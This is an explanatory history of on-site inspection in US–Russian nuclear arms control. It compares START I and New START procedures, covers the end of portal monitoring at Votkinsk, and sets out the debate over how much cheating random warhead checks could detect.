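# The retreat from on-site inspection in US–Russian nuclear arms control, from New START to its expiry in 2026

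## What on-site inspection is and how far it had gone under START I

On-site inspection is a visit by one country's inspectors to another country's facilities under treaty rules. American and Soviet inspectors began visiting each other's missile sites in 1988, under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. Inspections were most extensive under the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), signed in 1991 and in force from December 1994 to December 2009. Its successor, New START, took effect in 2011 with fewer inspections. Visits stopped in 2020, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving neither country with a treaty right to inspect the other's nuclear forces.

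At each step of the retreat from on-site inspection, it matters what the inspecting side could no longer find out and whether it could get the access back. Both depend on how much access it had originally and why negotiators had wanted it.

### Missiles, launchers and warheads

A strategic missile has the range to strike one superpower from the other's territory or from a submarine at sea. Strategic missiles include land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs). A launcher holds and fires the missile, and can be an underground silo, a tube in a submarine's hull, a heavy truck or a rail car. A missile and its launcher both count as deployed when the missile is in the launcher. The rest of a strategic force consists of heavy bombers, which are long-range aircraft that carry nuclear bombs or cruise missiles.

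The warhead travels inside a re-entry vehicle, a cone that carries it back through the atmosphere, and one missile can carry several. The Soviet SS-24, which moved by rail, had ten, and the SS-25, which moved by road, had one. Warheads are much harder to count than silos because a silo is large and fixed, so it shows up in a satellite photograph, while the re-entry vehicles sit at the tip of a missile behind a closed door. The photograph looks the same whether there are three of them or ten. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) of the 1970s limited launchers because nobody could verify warheads without the inspections that Moscow refused.

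### What satellites alone could verify

In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union monitored each other by "national technical means", which were satellites, sensors and signals intelligence that worked without entering the other's territory. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI noted in *Technology and politics* in 1985 that no treaty had defined the term. The United States did not want to list its secret systems, and any system left off a list might have lost the treaty's protection. The Soviet Union had at first called satellite photography illegal but dropped the objection in 1963 without explanation, most likely because its own satellites had become just as useful to it.

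Under the SALT agreements, each side promised not to interfere with the other's technical means of verification or conceal its forces in ways that impeded them. That was enough for counting launchers. For warheads, the negotiators agreed to count a missile built to carry several as carrying the largest number its owner had ever tested on it. The other side could work out that number from telemetry, the data a missile broadcasts during a test flight, which showed how often the missile manoeuvred to release a re-entry vehicle. But the Soviet Union began encrypting its telemetry in the mid-1970s, and the two governments were soon arguing over how much encryption the 1979 SALT II treaty allowed.

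Missile factories were also hard to monitor. The Congressional Research Service report *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* explains that American estimates of Soviet missile production were uncertain because technical means could not cover the plants at all hours or easily tell a vehicle carrying a missile from one carrying something else. This uncertainty mattered more once the Soviet Union deployed mobile missiles in the 1980s, since a country could in principle hide spare missiles and load them onto trucks later.

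Inspectors can settle some of the questions that satellites leave open, but their visits burden the host. The burden depends on the regime's intrusiveness, meaning how much it exposes: which places inspectors may enter, how often, with how much notice, and what they may see or measure there. These can vary independently, so a team that comes every month but sees only the outside of a shed may learn less than one that comes once, unexpectedly, and looks under a missile's nose cone.

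### Moscow changes its position

Soviet governments refused inspectors for four decades. In 1946 Moscow rejected the Baruch Plan, a US proposal to give an international body unlimited access to every atomic energy facility. Two years later Jacob Malik, the Soviet representative at the United Nations, argued that once his country had disclosed everything, the others would have learned what they wanted and would find a pretext to drop disarmament. The Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev compared American inspectors to a cat that promises to eat the mice and leave the bacon. The Arms Control Association recounts both remarks in *On-Site Inspections* and adds that Washington sometimes proposed inspections to embarrass the Soviets. The SALT talks became possible partly because President Lyndon Johnson had offered to rely on technical means as far as he could.

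In 1985, SIPRI judged the prospects for inspections on demand to be "virtually nil". It reasonably argued that a government will accept such inspections only if it already trusts the other side not to abuse them, so they become less necessary by the time they are feasible. But in September 1986 the Soviet Union joined 34 other states in the Stockholm Document, which let four-person teams inspect large military exercises with no right of refusal. States used the right only five times in 1987, according to *A New Treaty, A New Agency*, a chapter of official US history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists.

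A larger change than the inspection of military exercises came in April 1987, when the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev said in Prague that inspection must cover the missiles remaining after reductions, including those on combat duty, along with test ranges and factories. That month he also offered the US Secretary of State, George Shultz, more extensive verification than Washington was prepared for, as Soviet and American records in the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty 1987-2019* (2019) show. Bohlen, Burns and colleagues (2012) recall in *The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces*, however, that the Americans nearly always made the requests and the Soviets often resisted. Both accounts could be true, since the negotiation lasted seven years and the Soviets reversed their position near the end. Gorbachev wanted calmer relations abroad while he reformed a failing economy, and he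 doubted that the country should be spending so much on its military.

In March 1987 the United States proposed inspections at "any time and place", and the Soviet acceptance came as a surprise. Later that year, Time reported, American negotiators eased their demands, presumably because Soviet inspectors would have had the same rights in American plants.

President Ronald Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty on 8 December 1987. The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles within three years of its entry into force, and inspections continued for 13 years in all. The Arms Control Association counts 851 inspections. Americans carried out about 60 per cent of them, at 130 sites in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. The other side carried out the rest, at 31 sites in the United States and five West European countries. The association thinks it was probably excessive to continue inspections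 for a decade after the last missile was destroyed. In ADST's *The INF Treaty Part III Crossing the Finish Line* (2016), a collection of diplomats' recollections, an American participant said the period was chosen because experts expected the banned missiles to be obsolescent after about 13 years, so that even secret production would be worth little.

### The START I regime

START I applied these methods to the weapons that could reach the other side's homeland. It limited each side to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. The two sides shared a database giving the number, type and location of everything the treaty limited. They updated it every six months and notified each other of changes and movements in between. Inspectors checked entries in the database, but technical means remained the main source of information.

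There were twelve kinds of inspection, besides the permanent monitoring of missile plants.

| What inspectors checked | Kinds of inspection | How often |
|---|---|---|
| The baseline, or verified starting inventory | Baseline data; new facility; three kinds of exhibition, at which the owner displayed missiles and bombers | Mostly once for each site or weapon type |
| Numbers and types at declared sites | Data update | 15 a year, shared with suspect-site visits |
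| Secret assembly of mobile missiles at listed plants | Suspect-site | Within the same 15 |
| Re-entry vehicles on one missile | Re-entry vehicle | 10 a year |
| Mobile missiles back from an exercise | Post-exercise dispersal | Up to 40 per cent of the bases involved |
| Weapons and sites leaving the count | Conversion or elimination; close-out | As each case arose |
| Closed sites staying closed | Formerly declared facility | 3 a year |

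The yearly quotas add up to 28 short-notice visits for each side. The Arms Control Association reported in the treaty's later years that, in practice, inspections took place about twice a month.

The *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, published by the U.S. State Department, sets out the rules for short-notice visits. The inspecting side gave at least 16 hours' notice of a team's arrival, naming its members and the airport but not the site. Between 4 and 24 hours after landing, the team named the site and the kind of inspection. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, a US government commentary reproduced by FAS, details what followed. Starting an hour after the team named a missile site, nothing large enough to be or hold a missile could leave it. The host had nine hours to get the team there. For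 most kinds of visit, the inspectors then had 24 hours, which both sides could agree to extend by eight.

When inspectors arrived, their escorts gave them a diagram marking every relevant item. The inspectors checked the site against it, including any container big enough to hide another item. The U.S. State Department's *START Treaty Annex 8 to the Inspection Protocol* lists a neutron detector and a measuring tape among their equipment. They could not use a camera themselves, so if something looked wrong they asked an escort to photograph it twice, and each side kept a print.

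For a warhead check, the host also had to keep any closed silo doors and submarine hatches shut, and keep its submarines within five kilometres of the base. The team leader then chose one missile, and could also choose one launcher that the host had declared empty and send a few inspectors to confirm that it was. The host had to show that the missile carried no more re-entry vehicles than the database listed, but could cover the front end to protect the design.

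That number was set for each type of missile, so every missile of a type counted as carrying the same number of warheads, whatever was actually on it. Ten SS-24s counted as a hundred warheads even if some carried fewer. Inspectors checked that a missile carried no more than its assigned number, and did not necessarily learn how many it actually carried. The rule was very practical because it let the two sides go back to counting missiles, which is easier than counting warheads, with spot checks to discourage cheating.

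Ten spot checks a year is a small sample. If one missile in ten had carried extra warheads, ten random checks would have had about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one. If one in a hundred had, the chance would have been about 10 per cent. Small-scale cheating could well have gone unnoticed, but cheating on a scale that mattered militarily would have carried a high risk of detection every year.

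Even at this high point, inspectors could not go anywhere they liked. Suspect-site visits covered only plants on an agreed list. A government that suspected another building could raise the matter in the treaty's joint commission, where a special visit was one possible response. The United States also insisted on a right to exempt air bases from routine inspection while they prepared for conventional bomber missions, such as those flown in the Gulf War.

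### Why the treaty needed so many checks

START I set sublimits within its overall limits, and each sublimit drew a distinction that the parties had to verify. A treaty with a single limit on launchers could have relied on far fewer inspections.

Mobile missiles required the most verification. The treaty allowed each side 1,100 warheads on mobile ICBMs, and no more than 250 non-deployed mobile missiles and 110 non-deployed launchers for them. The worry was breakout, a rapid expansion beyond the limits using stored missiles. Verifying a limit on stored missiles requires knowing how many exist, so the checks had to follow each missile from production to destruction. Monitors at the factory gate, including Americans at Votkinsk in Russia, counted new missiles as they left. Inspectors could read each missile's unique identifier, a serial number that was also listed in the database. The owner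 reported each missile's moves between bases. After an exercise, inspectors could confirm that the returning missiles belonged at the base, and when a missile's service ended, the owner had to destroy it by a set procedure.

START I set a separate limit of 3,600 tonnes on each side's total throw-weight, roughly the load its missiles could lift, because the Soviet Union had started with a three-to-one advantage. Photographs do not show throw-weight, so the two sides agreed to broadcast nearly all telemetry from their missile tests without encryption and to exchange the tapes. They also displayed each type of missile so that the other side's inspectors could measure it. Bombers posed a similar problem, because those equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles formed a separate category under the treaty and inspectors had to learn to tell the variants apart. Inspectors also had to search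 weapons stores at bases where such missiles were not supposed to be.

The Congressional Research Service found that, besides helping to confirm compliance, inspections gave each side useful knowledge of the other's weapons and procedures, and that the regular contact eased suspicion. By 2002 the two governments were also relying on START I's verification provisions for the Moscow Treaty of that year, which capped each side at 2,200 deployed strategic warheads but had no such provisions of its own. The administration of George W. Bush argued that START I's were sufficient. That argument was weak because the new treaty did not define the warheads it limited, and neither side could confirm the other's figure. The Moscow Treaty's ceiling also applied only from 31 December 2012, more than three years after START I's inspections were due to end on 5 December 2009.

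## The end of monitoring at Votkinsk and the inspection gap of 2009 to 2011

The last American monitors left Votkinsk, a missile plant about 1,000 kilometres east of Moscow, on 4 December 2009, the day before START I expired. Americans had watched the plant's gate for more than 21 years. RIA Novosti's *Russia opposes monitoring of missile plants under new deal with U.S* (2009) reported that day that Moscow was insisting the next treaty should not allow them back. All other inspections stopped when the treaty expired and resumed in April 2011 under New START, but the monitoring at Votkinsk did not resume.

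### How the monitoring worked

In portal monitoring, inspectors are permanently stationed at a factory's gate to check everything leaving that is large enough to be a missile. It began under the INF Treaty because two Soviet missiles looked alike. Votkinsk had assembled the banned SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. FAS's *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of official US history, explains that the two had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters on similar railcars. The SS-25 had three stages to the SS-20's two, and its second stage was 20 centimetres longer.

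The first 24 Americans arrived on 2 July 1988. The treaty allowed each side up to 30 monitors, who could work around the clock and patrol the perimeter but could not enter the plant. At Votkinsk they weighed and measured railcars big enough to hold a banned missile. A cable then pulled the railcar through an X-ray machine, which showed the length and diameter of the missile inside its canister. Eight times a year the Americans could also require their hosts to open a canister and let them look inside.

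Soviet inspectors reached Magna, Utah, on the same day in 1988 to monitor Hercules Plant No. 1, which had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile. They could stop, measure and weigh large vehicles leaving the plant, although it had stopped making the motors a year before the treaty took effect.

START I kept the monitors at Votkinsk but changed their task from looking for a banned missile to counting permitted ones. The Congressional Research Service describes a fence around the whole site and a single gate, with scales and other measuring devices, for every vehicle large enough to carry a treaty-limited item. According to *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*, a 2007 fact sheet from the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, START I did not allow X-rays. The monitors instead looked inside large vehicles, measured each canister and recorded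 the unique identifier on each mobile missile. One inspector recalled that months could pass without a missile to inspect.

The United States had no mobile ICBMs for Russia to count in return. To help persuade Moscow to accept monitors, it classed its Peacekeeper missile as mobile, although it deployed it only in silos. That gave Moscow the right to monitor a plant at Promontory, Utah, for as long as the United States kept producing the missile.

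### Why Russia wanted the monitors out

Russia's right to monitor Promontory ended on 27 April 2001, a year after the United States gave notice that it had stopped making the Peacekeeper. Monitoring under the INF Treaty ended five weeks later in both countries. Under START I, the Americans could stay at Votkinsk because Russia was still assembling mobile missiles there. For the next eight and a half years, Americans checked new Russian missiles as they left the factory, while Russia had no monitors in the United States.

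The Moscow Times' *START Pact Expires as Negotiators Press On* reported that Moscow complained of this imbalance. Experts told AFP (2009) that Russia also saw the old rules as concessions by a weak Soviet Union in its last years. The complaint was accurate, although Russia lost little by having nobody in Utah, where there were no new long-range missiles to count. Its real grievance was exposing its own production and getting nothing comparable in return.

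By then the United States also had less need to count Russia's missiles. In the 1980s the Soviet Union had built dozens of new missiles a year. Russia was adding fewer than ten, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2019), and 15 years of counting had given the United States a good idea of how many Russia had. Any missiles hidden before START I would by then be ageing and probably poorly maintained. American officials also accepted the Russian argument that mobile missiles could make the nuclear balance more stable, since they are hard to destroy in a first strike. New START therefore set no separate limit on mobile missiles and no limit on spare missiles.

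Some Republicans in Congress were unconvinced. A senior Senate aide warned that without the monitors Russia "could deploy hundreds of missiles". In 2011 the Congressional Research Service gave an average of six or seven a year. At that rate Russia would have added only 60 or 70 over New START's ten years, so the aide's scenario required a large increase in production. But the Americans knew the production rate so well partly because they had monitors at the plant's gate, and they would be less sure of it each year after the monitors left.

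### Who gave up the monitoring

Russia had made clear years earlier that it opposed keeping American monitors at Votkinsk, and neither the Bush nor the Obama administration insisted on keeping them, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010).

The United States conceded monitoring at Votkinsk in the autumn of 2008. When talks on replacing START I began in 2006, Russia wanted another full treaty, while the Bush administration preferred looser arrangements, such as voluntary visits and data exchanges. The administration changed course in late October 2008 and sent Moscow a draft treaty that limited warheads rather than missiles, according to a news report quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Revisiting Votkinsk* (2009). Paula DeSutter, then the assistant secretary of state for verification, later confirmed to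 The Washington Times (2009) that the proposal had left out Votkinsk, though she dated it to November. She said that without a limit on missiles, there was no need to count every one Russia produced.

Extending START I could also have kept the monitors in place. The treaty allowed five-year extensions, and its members met in Geneva on 17 November 2008 to consider one. The Arms Control Association's *START Decision Put Off to 2009* reported that they made no decision. The Senate committee later noted that neither the United States nor Russia had proposed an extension.

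On 20 October 2009, American and Russian officials signed the documents that set out how monitoring at Votkinsk would end. Congressional officials said the Obama administration had told them it "got stuck" with a deal made under Bush. DeSutter replied that there had been only a proposal, and that nothing in it prevented the new administration from adding Votkinsk. She also argued that Obama's negotiators had more reason to keep the monitors, since they had chosen to limit missiles as well as warheads. Daryl Kimball, the director of the Arms Control Association, thought the negotiators could not have reopened the matter.

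DeSutter was right that an offer Russia had not accepted could not bind the next administration. But the offer had shown Moscow that Washington could do without the monitors, which would have made it harder to ask for them back. The Obama administration decided not to try. Senator Richard Lugar introduced a bill to preserve START I's inspection procedures, including those at Votkinsk, though an American law could not have obliged Russia to admit inspectors. The administration said the legislation was unnecessary, The Washington Times reported on the day the treaty expired.

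### What 48 hours' notice could and could not detect

Under New START, each side had to notify the other at least 48 hours before a solid-fuel missile left the factory and give the missile's unique identifier. The notice gave the United States time to point a satellite at the plant and perhaps see the missile leave. New START required identifiers on every ICBM, submarine-launched missile and heavy bomber, whereas START I had required them only on mobile ICBMs. As under START I, inspectors could check the identifiers against the shared database.

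Notification worked well for missiles that Russia declared. If Russia built one secretly, it would send no notice, American analysts would not know when to look, and a satellite passing over at the wrong hour would miss it. Under START I, the same missile would have had to get past the fence or through a gate where Americans checked every large vehicle. Cheating still carried some risk under New START, because a single satellite image of an unannounced missile leaving the plant would be evidence of a violation.

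Inspectors could use the identifiers to detect a secret missile if Russia later brought it to a declared base, since a missile missing from the base's list would indicate either a mistake or a violation. But they would never see a missile that stayed in an undeclared warehouse. The Congressional Research Service reported a further objection, that the Americans could not confirm that each identifier was unique because Russia supplied them itself. New START also dropped START I's special notifications and inspections for mobile missiles returning from exercises. Critics thought that Russia might use an exercise to bring extra missiles into a base.

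A secret missile would have been of limited use without a launcher, and New START capped each side at 800 launchers and bombers, including empty launchers. Monitoring at Votkinsk had also left some doubt about the number of missiles. In 1992 Robert Gates, then director of central intelligence, told the Senate that his agencies would have difficulty counting non-deployed mobile missiles under START I.

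Ellen Tauscher, the under secretary of state for arms control, acknowledged that the United States would not have "the same kind of oversight" at Votkinsk, but said that the new measures would provide everything it needed. That was a reasonable judgement about a plant that produced six or seven missiles a year. But the new system would work least well if Russia sharply increased production in secret, when an independent count would have been most valuable.

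### Sixteen months without inspections

Even the 48-hour notices did not start until New START took effect on 5 February 2011. For the 14 months before that, the United States had no monitors at Votkinsk and no right to know when a missile left. At the usual rate, Russia would have added about eight missiles in that time.

When START I expired, Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev promised to keep working together "in the spirit of" the treaty, but that promise gave inspectors no right of entry. Although American negotiators had spent the treaty's last week in Geneva seeking a "bridging" agreement to keep some verification going, the inspections and the messages about missile and bomber movements stopped. The two countries still warned each other of missile tests so that neither would mistake one for an attack. Ned Williams, who directed the American centre that handled the messages,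 said in 2010 that the United States had "less and less visibility" into the status of Russia's forces.

General Kevin Chilton, who commanded American nuclear forces, told senators that without a treaty the United States would have "no insight" into what Russia was doing. He said planners would have to guess at the size of Russia's forces, and might then build too few weapons or spend money on ones they did not need. Chilton was arguing for ratification, and "no insight" was an exaggeration, since he also said that the United States could make estimates using national technical means. *New START Verification* (Thielmann 2010), published two months into the gap, was more measured. It said that some of the benefits of 15 years of inspections would persist, but that the lack of a new treaty would do serious harm over time.

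One example of what the Americans were missing was the RS-24, a new mobile missile that carried several warheads and was made at Votkinsk. The head of Russia's missile forces had said that its assembly and deployment would begin once START I expired, so the monitors left just as the missile they would most have wanted to see was due to start leaving the plant. The Americans first had a chance to see one in March 2011, when Russia displayed it under New START.

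### How inspections restarted

Most of the delay came from ratification. The presidents signed New START on 8 April 2010, four months after START I expired. The treaty took another ten months to enter into force, and inspections began two months after that.

The two governments used some of that time to prepare. In May 2010 they exchanged lists and diagrams of the sites that inspectors could visit, according to a timeline in Defence IQ's *Arms Control and International Security New START*. Once the treaty was in force, they had five days to tell each other which types of aircraft would carry inspectors, 25 days to exchange lists of inspectors and 45 days to create the initial database.

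Inspections became possible on 6 April 2011, and the first American team arrived in Russia a week later, as the State Department's *Commencement of New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty Inspection Activities* (2011) announced. The team finished inspecting an SS-19 missile base on 16 April. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Off to a Good New START* reported that James Miller, a senior Pentagon official, told a Senate subcommittee the inspection had gone "about as expected". By the end of the year, each side had carried out all 18 inspections the treaty allowed it annually, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012).

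It helped that people on both sides still knew how to do the work. Russian inspectors had made their last START I warhead check at Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming as late as September 2009 (Knee, 2009, *Russians make history as START draws to end*). Former inspectors also sat on both negotiating teams and used their experience to simplify rules that had proved too expensive and clarify ones that had caused disputes.

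The two countries also had recent baseline data, last updated under START I in July 2009, and their forces were unlikely to have changed much since. New START could therefore do without a new round of baseline inspections. After a much longer gap or a rapid build-up, the old figures would have been a poor starting point.

None of this would have been enough if either government had opposed inspections. Relations had reached a low point after Russia's war with Georgia in August 2008, but Obama set out to improve them in 2009. Russia had wanted a full successor treaty since 2006. The agreement restored the visits that both governments wanted and left out the monitors at Votkinsk, whom only the Americans had reason to want.

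Both presidents favoured restarting inspections, but the restart depended on the US Senate, where a treaty needs two-thirds of the votes cast. The Senate approved New START by 71 votes to 26 on 22 December 2010. The treaty would have failed if seven of its supporters had voted against it.

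## How New START inspections worked and whether they were weaker

New START inspections began in April 2011. The treaty allowed each side 18 short-notice inspections a year, down from 28 under START I, and critics in Washington took the lower number as a sign of a weaker treaty. Up to ten were Type One inspections, at bases with deployed missiles or bombers, and up to eight were Type Two inspections, at sites with only non-deployed missiles or bombers. On a Type One inspection, however, the host had to tell inspectors how many warheads were on each missile at the base, and the inspectors could pick a missile and check. They had no such right under START I.

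### A Type One inspection, step by step

The two governments set out the procedure in the *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty*, which covered even the inspectors' badges and the size of their photographs. The inspecting side first gave notice that a team was coming and submitted a flight plan. American inspection planes used call signs in the odd hundreds and Russian planes used the even hundreds. At least two members of the team had to speak the host's language, and everyone wore civilian clothes.

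At the airport, the hosts examined the team's equipment and could impound anything they thought had a use other than inspection. The team was allowed tape measures, torches, compasses, pocket calculators and seals that would show tampering. The hosts provided the camera and took the pictures, as under START I. They also provided the satellite navigation receivers that inspectors needed to confirm a silo's location. Since a host could in principle have rigged a receiver, the team tested two of them at two known points near the airport, one chosen by each side. The team then kept the receivers sealed in a case until it reached the silo.

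The team leader named the base and the type of inspection within four hours of landing. The host then had an hour to freeze the base, as under START I. Missiles could not leave, and closed silo doors and submarine hatches had to stay closed. Crews could not start fitting or removing warheads, and mobile launchers had to stay in their basing areas. The host had up to 24 hours to bring the team to the site.

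At the base, the inspectors received a briefing. The shared database gave only the total number of warheads at each base, according to the Congressional Research Service, so the host had to tell the inspectors how many were on each missile. It had to give these figures before it knew which missile the team would choose. A host with extra warheads could leave them off the list and hope that the team picked a different missile. If it listed them, the base's total would be higher than the one in the database, although lawful changes since the last update might also explain the difference.

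The team then chose one missile. If it was in a silo, the inspectors used a receiver to confirm that their escorts had brought them to the right silo. The reading had to be within 12 seconds of latitude and longitude of the declared position, about 370 metres from north to south. The inspectors normally stood within 50 metres of the silo and could watch its rim from the moment the door opened. Escorts had to show them that no vehicle or container entering or leaving the area held a re-entry vehicle. A mobile launcher could be driven to another site for the count, and a submarine could sail there on the surface, but the inspectors were entitled to keep it in sight the whole way.

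Crews could prepare the missile's front section out of the inspectors' view, in the launcher, in a vehicle or in a special room. The U.S. State Department's *Procedures for Reentry Vehicle Inspections* shows that START I had given the host the same choice. A crew might use the opportunity to remove a warhead unseen. If the work took place in a closed room, the inspectors could search it beforehand for other re-entry vehicles and then watch or seal the exits. After the count they could search again, including under the shroud that normally encloses the missile's nose.

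The host could cover the re-entry vehicles to hide their design, but inspectors still had to be able to count them. Inspectors could look at the covers before crews fitted them and could measure any that had a fixed shape. Each inspector then had up to 15 minutes to view the front section from no more than five metres away and check the number of warheads against the number the host had declared for that missile.

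Some missiles also carry objects other than warheads, such as decoys, which can look like extra warheads under a cover. Escorts had to satisfy the inspectors that any such object was not nuclear. The host could choose whether to show this with a neutron detector, which works because plutonium gives off neutrons.

The neutron test compared readings near the object with the background level. Escorts took two background readings at least 50 metres from the missile's front section and averaged them. The threshold was B + 4√B, rounded up to a whole number, where B is that average. With a background of 100 counts, the threshold would be 140. Such random counts typically vary by about the square root of their average, so chance alone would very rarely produce a reading that high. The inspectors chose a point on the object, and the escorts took two readings there from between seven centimetres and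 two metres away. If the average of these two readings was at or below the threshold, the inspection report recorded the object as non-nuclear.

Besides counting warheads, the team could choose a launcher that the host had declared empty and look inside. If it found a missile there, it could count that missile's warheads too. At missile and submarine bases, it checked the maintenance or storage area against the declared numbers and types, and read the unique identifier on each non-deployed missile.

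At an air base, inspectors could choose up to three bombers and count the nuclear weapons on board. There were normally none, since neither country routinely kept nuclear weapons on its bombers. New START counted each nuclear-equipped bomber as one warhead however many weapons it carried, so these visits mainly confirmed which bombers were at the base and what type they were.

If an inspection left questions unresolved, either government could raise them in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, which normally met twice a year in Geneva.

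### Type Two inspections

Type Two inspections covered storage depots, repair and loading facilities, test ranges and training sites, but not missile factories. As with Type One inspections, the host had to freeze the site within an hour of the inspectors naming it. The inspectors compared the missiles and launchers they found with the declared data and read the missiles' identifiers. They did not count warheads because these sites had no deployed missiles.

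A team could also use one of these visits to confirm that a closed site was still closed, or that the owner had scrapped or converted a weapon removed from the count. At an eliminated silo, the inspectors checked the coordinates and looked at what was left. They viewed the remains of scrapped solid-fuel missiles and could read the identifiers on the first stages. They also checked that the seals on the weapons bays of sealed bombers in storage were intact.

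### Fewer visits, different checks

| | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Short-notice visits a year | 28 | 18: ten Type One and eight Type Two |
| Kinds of inspection | Twelve, including exhibitions | Two, plus exhibitions |
| Time to bring a team to the site | Nine hours | 24 hours |
| Warheads on missiles | A fixed number for each type; inspectors checked that a missile carried no more | The actual number on each missile; inspectors checked that it matched |
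| Warheads on bombers | One, eight or ten each, depending on equipment and country | One each |
| Unique identifiers | Mobile ICBMs only | All ICBMs, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers |
| Missile factories | Permanent monitors at the gate | 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuel missile left |
| Telemetry | Nearly every missile test | Up to five tests a year |
| Eliminating a silo | Excavate it to eight metres or blow it up to six | Either of these, fill it with debris and earth or gravel, or use another method |
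| Removing submarine tubes from the count | Cut out the missile section | Remove the hatches and related parts |

The Congressional Research Service called New START's 18 visits a year "essentially equivalent" to START I's 28, because each Type One visit combined a data-update inspection with a re-entry vehicle inspection. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* makes the same argument. The numbers match. Both treaties allowed ten warhead checks a year. START I's other 18 visits comprised 15 to check declared data or suspect sites and three to closed sites. New START allowed 18 comparable checks, ten during Type One visits and eight during Type Two visits.

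The two regimes were still not equal. Under New START, a team checked a base's data and counted warheads on the same trip, so inspectors had only 18 chances a year to catch a site unprepared. The Union of Concerned Scientists points out that Russia had far fewer sites than when START I began, so fewer visits were enough to get a clear picture. This is a good argument for the sites Russia declared. But comparing the number of visits leaves out the monitors at Votkinsk, who did not count towards START I's 28 visits and had no replacement under New START.

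The rules for eliminating weapons also became much looser, largely to save money. The United States had 100 empty silos that had once held Peacekeeper and Minuteman III missiles. It had never dug them out or blown them up, so START I still counted them as if they were loaded. Under START I, the United States would also have had to destroy most of a submarine to remove its launch tubes from the count. New START accepted simpler methods and let the owner devise others. The other side could ask for a demonstration but had no right to reject the method.

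### What ten random checks could catch

Each side declared its total number of warheads every six months. On Type One visits, inspectors checked that declaration one missile at a time and never counted all the warheads. This was meant to deter cheating, since a government that loaded extra warheads could not know which missile the inspectors would choose.

Ten random checks, the number START I allowed each year, have about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one overloaded missile if 10 per cent of missiles carry extra warheads. This chance is 1 − 0.9^10, since each check has a 90 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong. It rises to about 88 per cent with 20 checks over two years. The table gives the chances for other levels of cheating.

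| Share of missiles with extra warheads | Ten checks (one year) | Twenty checks (two years) | Seven checks (one year, with three visits to bomber bases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | 99% | 79% |
| 10% | 65% | 88% | 52% |
| 5% | 40% | 64% | 30% |
| 1% | 10% | 18% | 7% |

The first two columns show the odds if every Type One visit were to a missile or submarine base. Some visits actually went to bomber bases, which lowers the odds, as the last column shows.

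The calculation also assumes that every missile is equally likely to be chosen, that the host cannot remove the extra warheads in time, and that inspectors always count correctly through the covers. The first assumption is certainly too simple, because a team chose a base and then one missile there, so a missile at a small base could have a higher chance of selection than one at a large base. Inspectors also could not choose a submarine that was at sea. A cheating government might put its extra warheads where inspectors were least likely to find them. But inspectors did not have to choose at random, and could go wherever satellites or other intelligence had raised suspicions.

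The chance that random inspections will find hidden warheads depends on how many missiles are overloaded, not on the total number of extra warheads. If a country with 500 missiles hides 200 warheads by putting two extra on each of 100 missiles, ten random inspections have an 89 per cent chance of finding at least one overloaded missile. If it puts five extra on each of 40 large missiles, the chance falls to 57 per cent. Random inspections therefore work less well against a country whose missiles have room for many extra warheads.

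Even undetected cheating might have gained Russia little. The Obama administration argued that the United States could respond by adding large numbers of warheads to its own missiles and bombers. In September 2010, Robert Gates, by then secretary of defense, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that Russia could not achieve "militarily significant cheating" under the treaty.

### The dispute over whether the regime was weak

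In June 2010, while the Senate was considering the treaty, critics argued in the Heritage Foundation's *New START* that verification must become stricter as arsenals shrink. A hundred hidden warheads would add less than 2 per cent to a force of 6,000 but more than 6 per cent to a force of 1,550. They pointed out that in the late 1990s, when Washington and Moscow were discussing a limit of 2,000 to 2,500 warheads, people took for granted that such a treaty would need tighter checks than START I.

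The principle is sound and is a good argument for checking deployed warheads more accurately, as New START did. But much of the critics' case concerned missile production, stored mobile missiles and most flight tests, which the Americans would no longer monitor.

Thielmann had argued a month earlier that a treaty needs only the checks its limits require. New START did not limit throw-weight, for example, so it did not need START I's access to telemetry. More access would have produced more intelligence, but he did not think this alone justified demanding it. Each side also had secrets to protect. Mobile missiles and submarines survive a war by staying hidden, so a regime that constantly revealed their positions would make them easier to destroy.

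Both camps cited the SS-18, a very large Soviet missile, as evidence. START I counted it as carrying ten warheads. Thielmann estimated that it could carry nearly four times as many, and the Heritage Foundation cited a Russian news report that put the number at 36. The critics feared that, without START I's limits on throw-weight and on the number of warheads tested, Russia could load far more warheads onto its missiles than it declared. Thielmann thought heavy missiles would be less worrying under New START because every warhead on them would count towards the 1,550 limit and inspectors could check the actual load.

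Thielmann was right that New START gave better evidence of how many warheads a missile was carrying, but START I gave better evidence of how many it could carry. That capacity matters for breakout, a rapid increase in deployed warheads beyond the treaty's limits. Counting three warheads on a missile today doesn't rule out that it will carry ten next year.

Some of the critics' other claims were wrong or exaggerated:

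- The Heritage Foundation said that New START had deleted the requirement to prove that extra objects on a missile were not warheads. The *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty* required escorts to demonstrate exactly that, to the inspectors' satisfaction.
- It said that maintenance facilities, and the mobile launchers inside them, were off-limits. Inspectors could enter these facilities and check the numbers, types and identifiers of the weapons there, but they could not choose a mobile launcher there for a warhead count.
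- It said that the whole of Russia could now be a missile base. New START did drop START I's rule that confined up to ten mobile launchers to an area of five square kilometres. But Russia still had to provide a scale diagram of each basing area, with its boundaries and coordinates.

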